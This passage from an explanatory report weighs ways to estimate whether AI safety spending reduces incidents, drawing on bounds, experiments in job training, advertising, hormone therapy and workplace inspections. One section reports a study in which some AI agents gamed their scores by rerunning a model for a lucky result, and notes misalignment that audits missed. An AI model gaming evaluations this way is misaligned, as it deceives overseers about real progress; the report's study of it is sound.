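| Systems with large budgets are, on average, at least as dangerous as the others | −49.5 | +1 |
| The same is true among systems with the same risk rating | −49.5 | −12.5 |
| In addition, no group would have an incident rate above 40% with small budgets | −19.5 | −12.5 |

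The assumption that spending never causes an incident can be false. A monitoring tool with access to everything gives an attacker a new way in, and a developer that feels protected may take more risks. The assumption also applies only to actual incidents, not recorded ones, since better detection can raise the recorded number.

Large-budget systems had incidents 1 percentage point more often than the others. If large budgets go to more dangerous systems, the spending can't have raised the incident rate by more than that. If the same assumption holds within each risk rating, it gives a far more informative limit, which is that spending reduced the incident rate by at least 12.5 percentage points, the adjusted estimate from the earlier example.

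Careful developers and competition can both make this assumption false, because in either case the systems with small budgets may be the more dangerous ones. As with adjustment, it helps to ask staff why equally rated systems received different budgets. The requirement is weaker here, because the reasons can be related to danger as long as they led to a larger budget for the more dangerous system.

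The 40% limit in the last row comes from the worst-performing group in the records, high-risk systems with small budgets. It would be too low if developers had reserved large budgets for a few systems more dangerous than any with a small budget. None of the figures allows for chance variation in the observed shares. One group in the example had a single incident among 20 systems, so an analyst with real records would have to widen the limits.

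Manski and John Pepper (2018) used bounds to study American laws that make it easier to carry a concealed gun, on which other researchers had reached opposite conclusions. They assumed limits on how much crime rates could differ between states or change over time for reasons other than the law. Under the limits they considered reasonable, the laws seemed to increase some crimes and reduce others, and some effects changed over the years. With looser limits, they often could not tell whether the laws increased or reduced a crime. A study of AI developers, with fewer cases and worse records, would probably also have to choose between making a strong assumption and getting a vague answer.

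### When a lower limit is enough

Some decisions don't need a precise estimate. Suppose a large budget costs $1 million more per system than a small one, and an incident costs $10 million. If large budgets prevent incidents in at least 12.5% of systems, they save at least $1.25 million per system on average, so the company should pay for them whether the true figure is 12.5% or 40%.

The regulator in Gan's model has to meet its risk ceiling and development deadline at every level of safety productivity it can't rule out, so only the lowest of these levels matters. Meeting both is impossible if that level is below 0.57 of the reference productivity, and feasible if it is at least 0.69.

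A study that gives a wide range for productivity can therefore be more useful to this regulator than one that gives a narrow range, if its lower limit is higher. For example, the regulator can make the promise if a study finds that productivity is between 0.8 and 3 times the reference, but not if it finds a range of 0.5 to 1.1. Raising the lower limit also reduces the cost of the promise. At a limit of 0.69, the policy that works costs 13% of the value of five years of customer services, and customers receive nothing until development ends in month 30. At a limit of 1, the cheapest policy of this type costs about 4%.

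The lower limit on productivity must be above zero, because if productivity could be arbitrarily small, no ceiling that requires safety research could be certain to hold. Knowing that safety spending never does harm therefore doesn't help the regulator, even though it halves the range in Manski's calculation. The assumption about equally rated systems is more relevant because it can establish a minimum benefit.

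The thresholds don't change when Gan sets the disputed probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, 10% or 5% instead of 75%, because his ceiling falls in proportion to the hazard. They are more sensitive to whether safety knowledge lasts. If half of it became useless as models grew more capable, learning first and developing later would require a lower limit above 1.

An estimate from developers' records is a lower bound on the benefit of safety spending only if the remaining bias makes the benefit look smaller than it is. Unrecorded danger biases the estimate in this direction, but unrecorded carefulness makes the benefit look larger. If the bias from carefulness is stronger, the estimate is too high to serve as a lower bound, and a regulator relying on it could promise more benefit than the spending delivers.

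## Testing the corrections against experiments

Every correction for confounding relies on an assumption that researchers cannot confirm from the records. They can still test a correction in a field where somebody has run an experiment. They set aside the experiment's randomly chosen comparison group, estimate the effect from ordinary records instead, and compare the estimate with the experimental result.

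### Job training

Robert LaLonde ran such a test in 1986 with the National Supported Work programme, which gave Americans with very poor job prospects up to a year of training. The programme assigned places at random. The experiment showed that training raised earnings in 1978 by $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys and applied the standard regressions of the time. The estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative. Tests of how well each regression fitted the data gave little help in choosing between them.

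Male trainees had earned about $3,000 in 1975, far less than the men in the two surveys, who had earned about $14,000 and $19,000. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion. They kept the 185 male trainees whose 1974 earnings were known, and used propensity scores to compare them only with similar men in the surveys. Their estimates came close to the experimental result for this group, $1,794.

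In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2024) repeated the exercise with a range of modern methods. They also created smaller samples that contained only comparable men, and each sample had its own experimental result.

| Source of the comparison group | Plain difference in earnings | Estimates from modern methods | Experimental result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, all men | −$8,497 | All positive, several close to the experiment | $1,794 |
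| Second survey, all men | −$15,204 | From $4 to $2,420 | $1,794 |
| First survey, comparable men only | $1,483 | All close to the experiment | $1,911 |
| Second survey, comparable men only | −$1,505 | All negative | $306 |

Once the men were comparable, the choice of method mattered much less, but similar estimates could still be wrong. With the second survey, the methods' estimates implied that training had reduced earnings, although the samples were too small to rule out chance as the explanation.

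Imbens and Xu also used 1975 earnings as a negative control, since training could not have changed what the men earned before it began. With survey data, every method estimated that training had lowered those earnings. An analyst without the experiment would have had good reason to distrust even the estimates that turned out to be right. Imbens and Xu describe the combination of trainees and survey that produced those correct estimates as an outlier. With LaLonde's original sample of men, most of the modern estimates were still negative.

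A study of Massachusetts lottery players passed the same kind of check. Its data included six years of earnings before each win, which probably captured most of the lasting differences between players.

### Advertising on Facebook

Too little data was part of the problem in job training, but advertising researchers have had more data than any analyst of AI safety is likely to get. Facebook shows adverts to the people it predicts will respond to them, so those who see an advert would often have bought more than others even without it. In 2019 Brett Gordon and co-authors compared observational methods with 15 large experiments on the platform and found that the methods often gave different answers from the experiments.

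Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the test with 663 experiments, chosen to represent the large experiments that advertisers run on Facebook in the United States. The median experiment had 7.3 million users. The researchers, one of whom worked for Facebook's parent company, had more than 5,000 facts about each user. They tried propensity-score matching and double machine learning, which predicts who will see an advert and who will respond, then measures how the errors in the two predictions are related. The table shows the median increase that the adverts appeared to cause in each type of response.

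| Response to the advert | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Most experiments measured more than one response, which gave 1,673 comparisons. Double machine learning produced an estimate statistically indistinguishable from the experimental result in 415 of them (25%), and matching did so in 11%. Both methods usually removed some of the bias, but double machine learning made the estimate worse in about one case in five.

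Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook runs an automatic auction each time it has space for an advert, but it doesn't keep most of the information that decides the result. Thousands of facts about the user could not make up for that missing information. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the auction is the meeting where managers set a safety budget. The developer's records may include hundreds of test scores and still omit the worry that decided the amount.

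### Hormone therapy

Some famous failures had a simpler cause: the records and the experiment measured different effects. In the 1980s and 1990s, women who took hormones after the menopause had less heart disease than women who didn't. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that combined the observational studies and estimated that women taking both oestrogen and progestin had 0.66 times the risk of other women. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial that randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to this combination or a placebo, found that the risk was 1.29 times as high with the hormones (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63).

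Healthier women may have been more likely to take hormones, but the timing of the comparison also mattered. *Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains that the extra risk of a heart attack came mainly in the first years of use. The observational studies enrolled women who were already taking hormones, most of whom had passed that period, while the trial followed women from the day they started treatment.

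In 2008 Miguel Hernán and other colleagues reanalysed one of the main observational studies, which followed American nurses, as a series of target trials. In each, they compared women who had just started the therapy with women who had not. Starters had 1.42 times the risk of heart disease in the first two years (interval 0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 times the risk over the whole period. These results were similar to the trial's, so the reanalysis removed much of the contradiction between the study and the trial, but the interval for the first two years was too wide to prove harm by itself.

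A safeguard could create the same illusion. Suppose a new permission system causes accidents in its first month, while engineers learn to use it. Products that have had the system for two years will look safer than similar products without it, even if the accidents during the changeover outweighed the later benefit. The analyst has to count incidents from the day each product adopted the system.

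### Workplace inspections

Workplace safety is the closest parallel to AI safety spending, because inspectors also go where they expect danger. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety rules, targets industries and employers with many injuries. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) reports that 54% of OSHA's inspections in the 2015 fiscal year followed accidents, complaints, referrals or similar events. A simple comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces therefore suffers from both confounding and reverse causation.

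Most studies without random assignment found that inspections had little or no effect on injuries. Some tried to reduce the bias by comparing workplaces that OSHA inspected early in the year with those it inspected later, since the first group had more time to fix hazards. Li and Singleton warn that even the studies that found an effect may be confounded.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, studied a California programme that inspected some randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. They compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones between 1996 and 2006. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, with no detectable effect on sales, employment or business survival.

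The U.S. Department of Labor, in a review with the same title as the study, classes it as non-experimental and rates its evidence as moderate for two reasons. The researchers did not know the full list from which California had drawn the 409 workplaces, so they had to find a comparison group by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. Inspectors could also skip some of the randomly selected workplaces, and a few of these may have ended up in the comparison group. The department still has some confidence in the result, partly because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

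A federal programme provided a true lottery. OSHA listed workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average and, because it had too few inspectors to visit them all, often chose among them at random. The same three researchers analysed 13,251 workplaces that entered these lotteries between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports that being selected for inspection reduced injuries serious enough to keep people off work by 3% over the year of the inspection and the next three years. The result was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07).

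Only about 80% of the selected workplaces were inspected, so the effect of an inspection was about 4%, or 0.8 injuries. This is probably too low, because OSHA also inspected 24% of the unselected workplaces within the following three years. Dividing 3% by the difference between 80% and 24% gives about 5%, although this rough correction ignores the later date of those inspections. The published analysis, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a reduction of 9%, or 2.4 serious injuries, over five years. Even with random assignment, the analyst has to make choices, such as how long to follow the workplaces and how to treat inspections outside the lottery.

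Li and Singleton used a cut-off instead. OSHA gave priority to workplaces whose injury rate exceeded the cut-off, and crossing it raised the share of workplaces that received a planned inspection by 22.7 percentage points. They estimated that an inspection prevented 1.6 injuries per 100 full-time workers, about 20% of the average at the cut-off. They counted only injuries that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer.

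| Evidence | Comparison | Estimated effect of an inspection on injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Most earlier studies | Inspected and uninspected workplaces, or early and late inspections | Little or none |
| California | 409 randomly inspected workplaces and 409 matched ones | −9.4% |
| Federal lottery, first report | Selected and unselected workplaces, over four years | −4% |
| Federal lottery, published analysis | Randomly allocated inspections, over five years | −9% |
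| Federal threshold | Workplaces just above and just below the cut-off | −20% |
| Federal threshold, 2007 data only | The same | Small, not significant |

The last row comes from a 2016 report by Summit Consulting, whose result Li and Singleton reproduced when they used only that year's data. This suggests that estimates from a threshold design can be unreliable when they are based on a single year.

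Results from the better designs mostly indicate that inspections reduce injuries, as we would expect if targeting had hidden the benefit in plain comparisons. The estimated size of the reduction varies much more. The studies covered different injuries and workplaces, and the threshold estimate applies only to workplaces near the cut-off, which had more injuries than about 85% of those in the data. Some of the variation must also be due to chance.

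How much the disagreement matters depends on the decision. A federal inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency paid about $4,250 per serious injury prevented if each inspection prevented 0.8, and about $1,400 if it prevented 2.4. Both may be good value, but these figures exclude what employers spent to comply.

The lottery data also support sending inspectors to the most dangerous workplaces. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections would help most. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. A developer may likewise be right to spend most on its riskiest systems, even though this makes its records harder to interpret.

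### Why some corrections worked

Nobody has measured how often the corrections match experiments in a representative sample of studies across these fields. The 25% success rate comes from Facebook alone, and researchers often choose famous disagreements to study. Still, the statistical method mattered less than how people or machines had decided who received the treatment. The advertising estimates failed because the data lacked the information used to decide who saw the ads. The threshold design at OSHA needed no record of what inspectors were thinking, because a published rule changed the chance of an inspection.

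Comparing similar cases also made the estimates more accurate. LaLonde's first estimates compared trainees with men who had little in common with them, and dropping those men helped more than using a more sophisticated regression. In the hormone studies, much of the gap between the observational and trial results closed when researchers asked the same question as the trial and started follow-up at the same point.

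A developer that sets budgets by a written risk score is more like OSHA, which used a cut-off. If senior staff decide budgets in conversation, the developer is more like Facebook, and the analyst should expect adjustment to remove only part of the bias. Randomising some budget decisions would remove the need to rely on either comparison.

### Experiments inside a developer

No company is likely to draw its whole safety budget by lot, but it could randomise smaller decisions that it has to make anyway.

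| | Staggered safeguard | Extra review | Offer of safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chance decides | Which products or users get a safeguard first | Which of several similar projects get a second review | Which teams may take on a specialist first |
| Unit | A product or a group of user accounts | A project, such as a training environment | A team |
| Outcome | Incidents per million agent-hours, using one detector for everyone | Serious flaws that an independent team later finds, and incidents after release | Incidents per million agent-hours over the following year |
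| Ethical limit | No delay to a safeguard against severe harm that the company could switch on everywhere | Every project gets the normal review, and the riskiest always get both | No team loses staff it needs, and urgent cases bypass the lottery |
| Unknown about company-wide spending | Whether other safeguards work as well, and the long-term effect | What review achieves at the riskiest projects, and what else reviewers could have done | Whether hiring for every team at once would work as well |

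A staggered rollout suits a safeguard that the developer can't supply to everyone at once, perhaps because it needs a lot of computing power, as OpenAI's new monitoring does. Suppose a developer divides its users into five equal groups and adds one randomly chosen group each week. Over the first four weeks there are ten group-weeks with the safeguard and ten without. If an unprotected group has five incidents a week and the safeguard halves that number, the developer expects 75 incidents in total, just above the 73 needed to detect a halving. If incident rates also change from week to week, the developer should compare the groups within each week, which takes about 90 incidents. After the fifth week no comparison group is left, so the developer can't use the experiment to tell whether the benefit lasts.

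An experiment with extra review would most resemble the OSHA lottery, and some people would probably ignore the draw, as they did there. Suppose a second review reduces a project's incidents by 20%. If 80% of the selected projects and 24% of the others get one, as at OSHA, incidents will be only 12% lower in the selected group. Detecting that difference takes about 2,000 incidents, compared with about 640 if everyone follows the draw. The developer should still compare all the selected projects with all the others, whether or not they got the second review, because managers may give unplanned reviews to the projects that worry them. It should also leave flaws found by the extra review itself out of the incident count.

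Offers of staff come closest to measuring the effect of spending, because a specialist has a salary. Managers can refuse, so the lottery that assigns the offers serves as an instrument for having a specialist. If 70% of the teams with an offer take on a specialist and 10% of the others find one anyway, the offer raises the share of teams with a specialist by 60 percentage points. If teams with an offer average 8.8 incidents per million hours and the others average 10, the estimate is that a specialist prevents an average of 1.2 ÷ 0.6 = 2 incidents per million hours. This estimate applies only to teams that take on a specialist because they received an offer. A company with 30 teams might have to run the lottery for several years to get a useful answer.

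Spillovers could bias all three designs. For example, a specialist may also advise the team next door, which would make the measured benefit too small. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* uses OSHA's lotteries to compare injuries at workplaces according to whether a neighbouring workplace, or another with the same owner, was randomly assigned an inspection. A developer could test for spillovers by offering specialists to a quarter of the teams in some departments and three quarters in others. If teams without an offer do better in the departments where more teams received one, they are benefiting from their colleagues' specialists.

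Even a perfect set of such experiments would not measure the effect of the company's total safety budget. Much of that budget pays for things that all teams share, such as security for model weights or the authority to stop a release. A larger total budget might also lead managers to release models sooner, and a lottery between teams would miss this effect because it leaves the company's overall plans unchanged.

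### From a method's effect to the effect of spending

Developers already run experiments on safety methods, because they can train the same model with and without a method. In a large Anthropic study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and saw its scores on several tests.

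The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and kept one test hidden from the agents. On that test, the agents' top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the best method for deception closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, compared with 20% for ideas from human researchers.

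The comparison with people is weaker than it looks from those percentages. The 28 human researchers submitted ideas but couldn't revise them after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each received a score with a random error of 5 percentage points, the highest-scoring one would look about 13 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and 26 of the 1,601 methods were attempts to exploit it by rerunning the same model to get a higher score by chance. The check on general abilities was also coarse, since scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by up to 12 points, and none of these drops counted as a failure.

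For spending on a method to reduce incidents, the method must do more than raise a model's test scores. It must also improve the behaviour in real use, the company must use it in its products, and the behaviour must be one that causes incidents. Chen and colleagues call their tests proxies, and did not check whether the gains survive extensive later training on other tasks. A good score also does not guarantee good behaviour in real use. Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not detect misalignment as severe as its 2026 incidents later revealed.

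Suppose an experiment shows that the method removes 85% of deception in tests. The effect on total incidents also depends on three numbers that don't come from an experiment. If half of the improvement carries over to real use, the company applies the method to models that account for half of its usage, and deception causes a tenth of all incidents, then total incidents fall by 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 2%.

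Relating this result to spending requires more information. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. That excludes training chips, testing, and the staff who designed the tests and checked the results. A safety budget also pays for projects that find nothing, and the company might have discovered the same method without the extra money. To estimate the effect of spending, an analyst has to average over everything the extra money bought.

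Automation could also weaken the link between spending and protection. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. A developer that replaced some of that work with agents that cost $4 an hour might do more safety research on a smaller budget, and an analyst who saw only the budget would conclude that its safety effort had fallen.

### How much evidence to wait for

Testing the corrections takes time, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before acting can be a mistake. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are much harder to study than others, so the available evidence covers some risks poorly. Industries have also used calls for more research to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s.

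Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it, such as duties to assess risks, document their use of computing power and report incidents. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone the first kind, but consider it a reason to adopt the second, because such rules produce the missing evidence at a fairly low cost. Several of their 15 proposals would help an analyst of safety spending, although none requires developers to report that spending. Their argument is weaker for a law that forced developers to spend a fixed share of their budget on safety, because it would cost far more than paperwork and wouldn't by itself show whether the money did any good.

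Acting on weak evidence can also do harm. American prescriptions for hormone therapy rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because of its supposed benefit to the heart. The trial later found more heart disease among women who took the combined treatment. An AI safeguard that doesn't work uses up money and staff that could have gone to a better one.

Testing a safeguard before adopting it everywhere can gain more than adopting it everywhere immediately. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and is equally likely to prevent $30 million of harm a year or none. Adopting it everywhere without a test gains $5 million a year on average. Waiting for somebody else's evidence gains nothing in the meantime. If the developer instead gives the safeguard to a random half of its users for a year, it gains $2.5 million on average that year. Assuming the test gives a clear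 answer, the developer then keeps the safeguard only if it works, which gains $10 million a year on average. After two years, testing first has gained an average of $12.5 million, compared with $10 million for adopting the safeguard everywhere from the start.

The answer changes if a working safeguard would prevent $300 million of harm a year. Adopting it everywhere then gains $140 million a year on average, while the test gains $70 million in the first year and $145 million a year afterwards. The extra $5 million a year would take 14 years to make up for the $70 million lost by leaving half of the users unprotected in the first year. The developer should therefore protect everyone at once, and could still learn something by randomly giving users one of two versions of the safeguard.
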